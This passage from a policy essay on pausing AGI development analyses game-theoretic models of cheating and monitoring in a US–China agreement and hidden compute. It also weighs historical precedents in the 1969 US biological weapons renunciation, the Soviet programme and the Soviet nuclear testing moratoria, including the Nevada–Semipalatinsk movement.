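By Gan's catch-up equation, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In a joint pause the follower stops too, so the gap in capability stays the same. But both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can use more of them. Gan calculates that the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it did so after two years. The leader would have less time to notice and respond the longer the pause lasted.

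Gan uses a game to find out when this would ruin the agreement, with each government scoring the possible outcomes. A breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. A joint pause is worth 2.5, a race 1.0, and pausing while the other side breaks out 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides race if there is no monitoring.

Suppose a country caught cheating in time gets only the value of a race, because its rival restarts. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so cheating is the better choice unless monitoring has at least about a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time.

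Gan measures monitoring by m, the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout. The chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With 12 months to respond, a rate of 0.032 is enough, but with less time the rate has to be higher. Monitoring reduces the value of a joint pause to each country by 27 × m. Before that reduction, a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 0.056.

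| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the value in the last column falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. That happens after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months.

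If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8. The game ends at that point because a breakout could no longer succeed before the scheduled restart at the end of Gan's proposed 36-month pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, the leader would need 13.8 months to respond but have only 12, so there would be no voluntary agreement.

The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and verify it. In Gan's example, this reduces the assumed chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes the agreement more valuable to both sides and extends it to month 25.5. Slow responses shorten the agreement. The baseline agreement would end at month 14.8 if the leader took one month to restart its programme, and at month 10.9 if it took two.

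### What the dates depend on

The dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also only illustrative. The game does show that an agreement can fail even when neither side has visibly gained on the other.

The dates also depend on the follower being weak. If diffusion supplied 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81, the agreement would last only 2.5 months, and the baseline cost would never deter a follower that had kept pace entirely by itself. If China needed five to ten months to catch up, which seems more realistic than 12, voluntary cooperation would last about a year at best.

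Another problem with Plan A is that the two countries would pause at or near the same level, so any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can work only if a small lead is useless. If a decisive advantage required a 12-month lead, cooperation would last 12.4 months, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. If a six-month lead were enough, cooperation could never start.

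The standard for deterrence is also low, since 68 per cent of breakouts would still succeed at the minimum level of monitoring. That level may be enough to make cheating unattractive, but it would hardly reassure anyone who thinks a single successful breakout could cause human extinction. By the same formula, reducing the success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. This would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, but the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The burden of each unit of monitoring would have to fall by more than two-thirds for the agreement to remain better than a race.

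Fear of AI can undermine deterrence too. The leader threatens to restart the race if the rival cheats, but this is believable only if the leader would rather race than let the rival go ahead alone. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the main model, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused. Its threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A government that fully accepted the campaigners' view of the danger would therefore need some other way to punish cheating.

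Two of Gan's assumptions are probably too pessimistic for these drafts. The first is that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. The MIRI draft lets the Council cap yearly chip production, and if compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. Plan A gives up this advantage by continuing to build. The second is that a country can break out with its whole programme in secret. With inspectors in every declared data centre, it could secretly use only the chips it had hidden.

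### Hidden chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly through their size, power use and sales records. According to Alexander, it calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Gan's equations give a similar answer. Suppose a hidden project had 1.5 per cent of the leader's chips, used them all for research, and could neither add more nor learn from anyone else. It would take about 15 years to make the progress the leader would make in 18 months at full speed. With 10 per cent of the chips it would take about six years, so the result depends heavily on an accurate chip count. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members disagreed about hidden projects and remain quite uncertain.

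MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, isn't sure about 1,000, and expects serious difficulty below 100. Its limit of 16 H100s is therefore well below what anyone can reliably detect. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and 10²⁶ in a little over three years.

MIRI answers that a hidden project also needs skilled people, and only thousands or tens of thousands have the right skills. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work, and any of them might reveal the project. This protection will weaken as AI systems take over the research, because a government can copy a model much more discreetly than it can recruit a laboratory's staff.

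### Research that needs few chips

Some progress requires hardly any compute. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements only help at scale. A small secret group could come up with promising ideas but would struggle to find out which ones would work in large models.

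Making the research illegal would also deter most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

Plan A instead requires companies to publish their new algorithms, while a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. In the discussion of the announcement, one critic objected that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan is already meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that under the critic's scheme both governments would still have the dangerous method, and either could use it without the other knowing.

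Publishing is also dangerous because a country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once, as *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes. MIRI's draft avoids this by banning the research itself, but the ban restricts scientific freedom far more and is the hardest part of the draft to verify.

### Training limits that catch less each year

A limit on operations becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If a treaty banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a company that learned to train a frontier model with fewer could do so legally. Scher and colleagues note that public data allow confident estimates of training compute for only some models, so inspectors would also need the companies' own records.

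MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, but that margin wouldn't last either. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the same drop would take two years.

The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Council has to approve the change. But with a lower limit on training, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters and, at some point, monitor home computers, which MIRI opposes. The ban on research is supposed to prevent that. Without it, the training limits would provide only a few years of delay.

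### States that refuse

A US–China agreement would still have to deal with other countries. MIRI's draft would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, although they could rent monitored chips abroad. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth AI creates. Because the chip supply chain is so narrow, these measures might work on most governments.

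MIRI proposes sanctions against countries that still refuse, then sabotage, then force as a last resort. It cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built them, faced sanctions and kept its arsenal. The precedents are therefore little evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed a data centre in China, or China bombed one in the United States.

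Some strategists think the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had just bought the newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As the Center for AI Safety describes it, rivals would sabotage a state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, much as they would retaliate against a nuclear attacker. The attacks could range from quietly corrupting a training run to striking a data centre.

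If they are right, the usual objection to a unilateral halt is weaker. After halting, the United States could still disable a Chinese project that went too far, without building a dangerous system itself. It would also have the other punishment that a frightened leader needs in Gan's game.

Critics doubt that the threat works this way. A government would have to know how far its rival had got, decide when to strike, and convince the rival beforehand that it would. It would also risk war with a nuclear power. Research that needs only a few chips offers no obvious target, and a developer can keep copies of a model in several places. The claim that sabotage already deters a race is especially hard to reconcile with events in 2026, when American companies were using AI to build better AI and Chinese companies were a few months behind.

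An agreement would help with some of these problems, since inspectors could report on each side's progress and the text would define violations. It wouldn't make a strike on a nuclear power any safer, so both drafts work best if neither government has to carry out its threat to strike.

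## The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This is the clearest case of a great power ending a weapons programme alone while its main rival continued. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning such weapons and secretly broke it on an enormous scale, yet the United States came to little harm.

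### Why Nixon stopped

President Nixon ordered a review of germ and chemical weapons soon after taking office. The National Security Council staff summarised the results that October and concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". They were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict their effects or confine them to a target. They were also poor weapons for retaliation, because it would take too long to detect an attack, strike back and wait for the enemy to fall ill. They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war.

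Nixon's choices ranged from a full arsenal to research for defence only. The Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended defensive research only, and every agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff. So Nixon ended a programme that the Pentagon's civilian leaders no longer wanted.

In his public announcement, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), Nixon said germ warfare could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Safire, who drafted the renunciation, recalls in *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored* that Nixon privately explained to him that the United States would never use germs, so they couldn't deter anyone, and said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

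Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. His formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, ruled out using them first but kept an arsenal for deterrence and retaliation. Officials generally agreed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than America's. So Nixon disarmed unilaterally when he thought the weapons were useless, but not when the Soviet threat looked real. Not everyone shared his low opinion of biological weapons. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the American programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years of effort.

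Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its whole stockpile, with American and foreign journalists watching. It converted the facilities to other uses, including cancer research, and continued to study defences such as vaccines.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August 1969, but only Canada backed it before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons but has no inspection system.

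Campaigners for an AGI halt can fairly point out that a unilateral halt helped to produce a mutual one in less than two and a half years. But the lack of inspections mattered less to the US than it would in an AI treaty. The US had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so it lost almost nothing by signing, even if Moscow cheated.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the effort was faltering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a programme scientist who said the military command had considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers suppressed genetics.

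Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted to catch up with Western genetic engineering and saw that the military could pay for it. He reportedly said the party leadership would not fund ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the germ weapons programme, supported him. The leadership approved a huge expansion of the programme around the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention.

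Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly answered to the military. Leitenberg writes that Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, health and agriculture together ran 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest any nation has undertaken.

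In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American analysts went back through satellite images, found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, and soon concluded that it had leaked.

But the evidence did not convince everyone. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the CIA consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long advocated a ban on germ weapons. Meselson doubted the leak, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. Moscow did not let him bring a team to Sverdlovsk until 1992. The team saw autopsy slides showing that victims had inhaled the spores, and its study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of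 1979* (1994), found that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that officials decided that December to keep up the story about Sverdlovsk. In January the Soviet Foreign Ministry proposed sharing a little information with the Americans, but it backed down the day after the defence minister objected. Britain and the United States protested formally in May 1990, but in August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

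Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president after the Soviet collapse, admitted the violation privately to President Bush in February 1992 and publicly in May. He ordered an end to the programme, but the officers who had run it kept their jobs. Russia promised in September to open its military laboratories to British and American visitors, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. The laboratories were still closed in 2016, when Zilinskas wrote that Russian officials had gone back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive.

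### Did Moscow believe the American halt was real?

Many people inside the Soviet programme apparently did not believe that the United States had given up biological weapons. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had all had to attend briefings where the KGB claimed that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation through former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial.

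American agencies had made the problem worse. The FBI and the US Army were already feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After the United States publicly renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that it had a secret germ weapons programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

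How much the deception mattered is disputed, even between accounts by the same historian. In 2012 Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the programme that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He relied on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, and noted that the deception does not appear in Central Committee papers. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so its absence is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

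The other evidence suggests that distrust helped the Soviet programme's supporters but didn't create the programme. Senior intelligence officers probably knew that the Americans had stopped, and Soviet spies never found the supposed secret laboratories. But Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to win money for weapons. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told doubtful generals that the Americans had merely moved the work to universities and private companies. He also suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened those generals' view that biological weapons were useless. If so, the American halt did a little to weaken support for the Soviet programme, and better proof of the halt would have made Smirnov's case harder to argue.

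Better proof that the US had stopped could also have encouraged Moscow to cheat. One attraction of a secret programme was that Moscow would have weapons its enemies did not know about and had no defences against. A government that wants that advantage has more reason to cheat once it is sure its rival has stopped. Soviet behaviour looks much more like the prisoner's dilemma than the assurance game.

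Proving a halt is also hard. The United States could show visitors an empty laboratory, but not that no other laboratory existed. If it shut down its AI companies, Chinese officials could suspect that the work had moved to a classified site. Destroying model weights in public, as Stop AI's plan might require, would not prove that nobody had kept a copy.

The case also gives a rough idea of how quickly a country gets caught without inspections. Pasechnik defected 210 months after the convention opened for signature. If that was a typical wait, the chance of discovery in any 12-month period was about 6 per cent. If the first press reports about Sverdlovsk, in October 1979, count as the discovery, the chance rises to about 12 per cent. In Gan's game, it must be at least 32 per cent to make cheating unattractive. One case can't establish a rate, but this one suggests that spies and defectors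 alone would be too slow to protect an AI agreement.

### What the halt cost

Historians have not been able to show that the American halt slowed the Soviet programme. But a country considering a unilateral halt also has to ask whether continuing would make it safer, and continuing probably would not have made the United States safer in 1969. American biological weapons could not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, and American nuclear weapons already gave Moscow a reason not to attack.

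The Soviet weapons were also less of a threat to Americans than the size of the programme suggests. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles, and the bombers that would have carried the weapons could not reach the continental United States. Europe and China were within range and bore more of the risk. Nobody tested in a war whether nuclear deterrence would have worked. The convention did at least force Moscow to hide its arsenal, so Moscow couldn't openly threaten anyone with it.

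### How far the comparison with AGI holds

Nixon gave up very little of value. Germ weapons had no commercial market, and the government owned the programme, so a presidential order could end it. AGI would be useful in almost every industry, and the companies trying to build it have investors, customers and lobbyists. The convention could ban weapons while still allowing vaccines and medicines. That line is much harder to draw in AI, because the same general model might be used to discover drugs, plan a cyberattack and help build its successor.

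AGI could also be decisive, unlike anthrax. Nixon could ignore a Soviet lead in biological weapons because he had a stronger weapon in reserve. Prasad and Welch disagree with Arbel and Tokson about whether nuclear weapons would protect the United States equally well from a China with AGI. If Arbel and Tokson are right about deterrence, 1969 is a more encouraging precedent than it first appears.

Frontier AI is harder to conceal than biological weapons. A germ weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, and the National Security Council's staff thought almost any industrial country could make the agents. Frontier AI needs large numbers of chips, which inspectors could count. It is still harder to monitor than nuclear testing, because instruments abroad can detect an underground explosion. AI research that needs few chips would be harder to detect, more like work on biological weapons.

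Biological weapons and AGI are most alike in the danger they pose to their own developers. Besides the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, smallpox escaped from a Soviet weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea in the early 1970s. According to Zilinskas, it infected a scientist on a research ship, who carried it back to port, and several people died. Nuclear deterrence offers no protection against that kind of accident, or against an AI system that its own developers can't control. An American germ programme would not have helped either, and a disease could have escaped from it too. This is the 1969 case's best argument for a unilateral AGI halt, though it is weaker if the danger comes from whichever system is built first.

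The same accidents give little reason to hope that a frightening failure would persuade Beijing to stop. Yeltsin said that after the Sverdlovsk accident, the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, ordered the production facilities scrapped. Instead, the military moved production to a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, and used a strain three times as lethal. The plant could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

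## Soviet nuclear testing and the movement that helped end it

When anthrax leaked from the plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat and went on producing anthrax. In February 1989, radioactive gas escaped from a nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic. This time, thousands of people met within two weeks to demand that Moscow close the site, and the military never tested there after that October. The Soviet government had already stopped testing once before, without waiting for the United States to do the same.

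### A halt that nobody joined

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985). He planned to halt tests for five months but kept extending the halt, which lasted almost 19 months.

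An earlier Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, stopped testing in 1958, and President Eisenhower joined him five months later, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). That joint halt helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned all tests except underground ones. But the Soviet Union had abruptly resumed testing in 1961, with some 40 explosions in a few weeks by the White House's count.

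In December 1985, President Reagan's White House cited that breakout as a reason not to trust moratoria (Reagan Library, 1985). Reagan had already said that the United States would join a permanent ban only once it could match Moscow militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. In a September 1986 speech, he said that tests showed whether American warheads worked, helped engineers build satellites and tanks that could survive a nuclear attack, kept American weapons ahead of Soviet defences, and guarded against a surprise Soviet breakthrough (Reagan Library, 1986).

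The first three reasons would have held even if the Soviet Union had never tested again. Reagan ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, preferring to test whether or not the Soviet Union did, and Gorbachev's restraint could not change that ranking.

The Soviet testing moratorium also became harder to defend at home. In April 1986, after two American tests in three weeks, Moscow declared itself free to resume testing (Los Angeles Times, *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*), but held off. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium again in August, FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noted that he was making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public.

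That December, seven senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, advised the Central Committee to end the halt. In a secret memo, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), they counted 23 American tests since the halt began and warned that continuing it might harm Soviet security. But they also thought the halt had been politically valuable and wanted to keep the credit for it, so they proposed waiting for the first American test of 1987 and then resuming tests at about the old rate.

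The United States held a nuclear test in early February, and the Soviet Union ended its moratorium with a test on 26 February. A Soviet general told reporters that the moratorium had not weakened his country, though it had come close to upsetting parity. Another Soviet source called the test a "political explosion" meant mostly for a domestic audience, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *End to Soviet test ban*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported that the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests since the moratorium by mid-September.

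Gorbachev could risk a halt in testing because a country that stops testing keeps the warheads it has. The United States would lose more by halting AI. If China needs five to ten months to catch up, a 19-month halt would erase the American lead.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The halt did bring American scientists to the area around the test site. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Gorbachev, suggested in October 1985 that private groups set up a laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, since they needed nobody's permission. In May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. Velikhov got government approval within a week.

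The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first seismic station started work on 9 July 1986, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site (Cochran, 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). The Central Committee's formal endorsement, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), is dated the day the first station opened. In it, the Committee also told the propaganda department to get the project on television.

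The stations could help settle a dispute over Soviet compliance with a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. American experts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves that reached instruments abroad. But the rock beneath the Kazakh site absorbs less seismic energy than the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger from a distance than an American one of the same size. Cochran reported that the evidence of violations disappeared once analysts corrected for this. The stations could make the correction more exact by recording American tests, whose true size Washington knew. Cochran also cited a calculation that 40 such stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the Soviets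 muffled the explosions in underground caverns.

Both governments limited what the scientists could do. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, an official flew to each station before every explosion and sealed the instruments, and in the first weeks the stations were out of action about half the time. The Reagan administration called verification an obstacle to a ban, yet it obstructed people who were working on it. It barred Soviet seismologists from the American stations unless they first attended a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The Soviets refused, so their visas allowed them only seven days in the country.

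The two governments' responses to inspection suggest that Moscow was more serious about a test ban than Washington. But at the time Moscow was also hiding Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme. Similarly, if Beijing admitted inspectors to some of its data centres, that would be encouraging about those sites but only weak evidence about anything else.

In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to suspend tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and his co-authors, who all took part in these exchanges, say the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House. Reagan threatened a veto, and supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate.

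### The Nevada–Semipalatinsk movement

The Soviet military carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk over 40 years, according to Kassenova (2011), a specialist in nuclear politics. More than a million people lived in the surrounding region. Testing moved underground after 1963, which spared residents the worst of the fallout, but the explosions still released radioactive gas.

Nuclear tests on 12 and 17 February 1989 leaked enough radioactive gas to set off Geiger counters in Chagan, a nearby military settlement. The news reached Olzhas Suleimenov, a famous poet who headed Kazakhstan's Writers' Union and was standing for the new Soviet parliament. On 26 February he went on Kazakh television to present his candidacy, but set aside his script and told viewers about the leaks. He denied the official claim that the gas was harmless and asked people to come to the Writers' Union hall in the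 capital, Alma-Ata. More than 5,000 came two days later, according to Rozsa's *The Nevada Movement* (2020). Suleimenov named the movement after the Nevada Test Site, where Americans were protesting against their own government's nuclear tests.

The movement wanted Moscow to close the site, stop making nuclear weapons, release its data on radiation victims, map the contaminated land and give citizens control over nuclear waste. The movement's own *Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990) reports that more than a million people signed in support during March.

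Few of the movement's leaders had organised a protest before, and Suleimenov appealed to foreign groups for help. Yeshua Moser, who trained activists for the American Peace Test, a Nevada group, flew from Moscow to Kazakhstan. He taught the tactics that Americans had used at their own test site, and Kazakhs combined them with local customs. On 6 August, protesters rallied near the Semipalatinsk site and threw stones at it, a traditional way of driving off evil.

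Suleimenov told Dmitriyev (1989), in *Semipalatinsk-Nevada as viewed by a people's deputy of the USSR*, that more than 50,000 people had attended the largest rally. Later accounts repeat that figure and the figure of a million signatures, but both seem to come from the movement itself. If they are right, about 0.3 per cent of Kazakhstan's 16.5 million people attended the rally and 6 per cent signed.

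The military kept testing, but much less often. It held its next test on 8 July and invited the movement's representatives and the press to watch. More tests followed on 2 September and 4 October. That month the miners of Karaganda, a coal region with two million people, threatened to strike unless the tests stopped. The military tested again on 19 October, and large crowds protested in several cities over the next three days.

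This time the politicians acted. On 23 October Suleimenov put the movement's demands to the Soviet parliament, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, supported them. On 14 November Kazakhstan's parliament voted unanimously to ask Moscow to consider closing the site. Three days later the Soviet prime minister announced that there would be no more tests that year, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing*. The government also admitted that it had cancelled 11 of 18 planned tests because of the movement. The movement's chronology gives dates for six of the remaining seven.

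### From a pause to a ban

The October explosion turned out to be the last at Semipalatinsk, but nobody knew that yet. In early 1990 the government offered to close the site by 1993 after another 27 tests. The movement refused. It also rejected a proposal to move testing to Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, and joined forces with campaigners there. The military still secretly set off a bomb on Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990, which was the last Soviet nuclear test.

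Kazakhstan's parliament banned testing there that December. On 29 August 1991, days after a failed coup against Gorbachev, the republic's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the Semipalatinsk test site. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to all Soviet tests in October, and Boris Yeltsin announced one for Russia three weeks later.

In October 1992, President Bush signed a law that imposed a moratorium on American nuclear tests and required the government to start negotiating a complete ban. The resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. According to von Hippel and his co-authors, every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has nevertheless complied since 1998, although both Trump administrations accused Russia and China of small secret tests.

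In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Nuclear Testing in Kazakhstan*, Kassenova calls this chain of events from the Kazakh steppe to the treaty a butterfly effect. The American step is the hardest to credit to the movement, because a majority of the House had wanted a moratorium since 1986, before the movement existed, and the Soviet Union, America's rival in the arms race, had dissolved by 1992. Rozsa, who gives the movement a lot of credit, also says the absence of a Soviet threat helped American activists win over Congress.

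The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing first three times, in 1958, 1985 and 1991. The United States followed within five months the first time, refused the second time, and followed after a year the third time. Soviet restraint was never enough by itself to change American policy, but it helped when an American president or Congress already wanted to stop.

### Why the Moscow Trust Group failed

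Seven years before Suleimenov's broadcast, eleven people met reporters in the Moscow flat of the artist Sergei Batovrin to announce a Group to Establish Trust Between the USA and the USSR. They insisted they were neither dissidents nor anti-Soviet, according to *K.G.B. clamps down on group* (The Press, 1982). But their group criticised both countries, whereas every other Soviet peace group had official approval and blamed the arms race on the United States.

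Within days the police were detaining members and cutting off their telephones. That August the authorities put Batovrin in a mental hospital for a month after he tried to exhibit paintings about Hiroshima, according to The Spectator (1983). The Peace Calendar (1983) reported that Alexander Shatravka got three years in a labour camp for collecting signatures for the group's founding appeal. In 1989, by contrast, the Nevada–Semipalatinsk movement could collect signatures openly across a whole republic.

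Gorbachev's policy of openness, or glasnost, did much to make the movement possible, but he had been in power for almost two years when his government crushed another protest in Alma-Ata. In December 1986 thousands of Kazakhs objected to his choice of a Russian outsider to run the republic. Police and soldiers arrested thousands and beat hundreds, and at least three people died. By 1989 people were freer to protest, and Suleimenov's cause sounded less like a challenge to the party. He also registered the movement as a legal organisation within days.

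His position also helped. Only a trusted member of the cultural establishment could have got in front of a television camera, and he could carry the movement's demands into the Soviet parliament. Batovrin had no such access, although his father was a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations. The state had refused several other members of his group permission to emigrate, which made it easy to portray them as disloyal.

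People around Semipalatinsk also believed that the tests were already making them and their children ill, whereas the Trust Group warned of a nuclear war that might never come. Historians still argue about how much the government knew and how much damage it did, as *Unraveling the Secrets of the Past* (Werner and Purvis-Roberts, 2005) describes, but residents did not have to imagine the danger. For most people in China or Russia, the danger from AGI is more like the nuclear war the Trust Group warned about.

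Kazakh leaders had their own reasons to agree. Nazarbayev quietly supported the movement and hoped it would produce a settlement he could get through parliament. Closing the site also meant taking control of Kazakh land from Moscow. According to Lossi 36's *Ecology, Memory, and Protest in late Soviet Kazakhstan* (2026), the political scientist Jane Dawson argues that anti-nuclear protest in the Soviet republics was largely a substitute for nationalism and faded once they became independent. If so, some of the movement's support came from a grievance that had little to do with nuclear testing.

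Foreign contacts probably mattered least. The Trust Group had some too, and The Spectator wrote that the authorities were reluctant to suppress it completely because Western disarmament campaigners were watching, but Shatravka was still sent to a labour camp. Americans gave the Kazakh movement training and publicity, but it had already filled a hall without their help. Kairat Umarov, one of its activists, toured nine western US states in early 1990 with Pauline Esteves, an elder of the Western Shoshone, on whose land the Nevada site stands. He told American audiences to fight for peace at home first, because the Soviet Union would find it much easier to stop if they succeeded. Stop AI also aims to halt AGI development in the United States first, then in other countries.

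### The movement and the Soviet collapse

Testing at Semipalatinsk stopped in October 1989. The timing fits the strike threat, the October demonstrations and the vote in Kazakhstan's parliament much better than it fits the Soviet collapse or Gorbachev's dislike of testing, and Soviet officials credited the movement. The collapse can't explain the halt, because the coup came almost two years later. Gorbachev's dislike of testing can't fully explain it, since he had allowed tests to resume in 1987 and they continued through the first eight months of the protests.

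The pause might not have lasted without the Soviet collapse. Moscow wanted 27 more tests, and the explosion on Novaya Zemlya showed that protesters in one republic could push testing elsewhere without ending it. Closing the site for good required a republic that could defy Moscow, which had just lost most of its authority in the failed coup.

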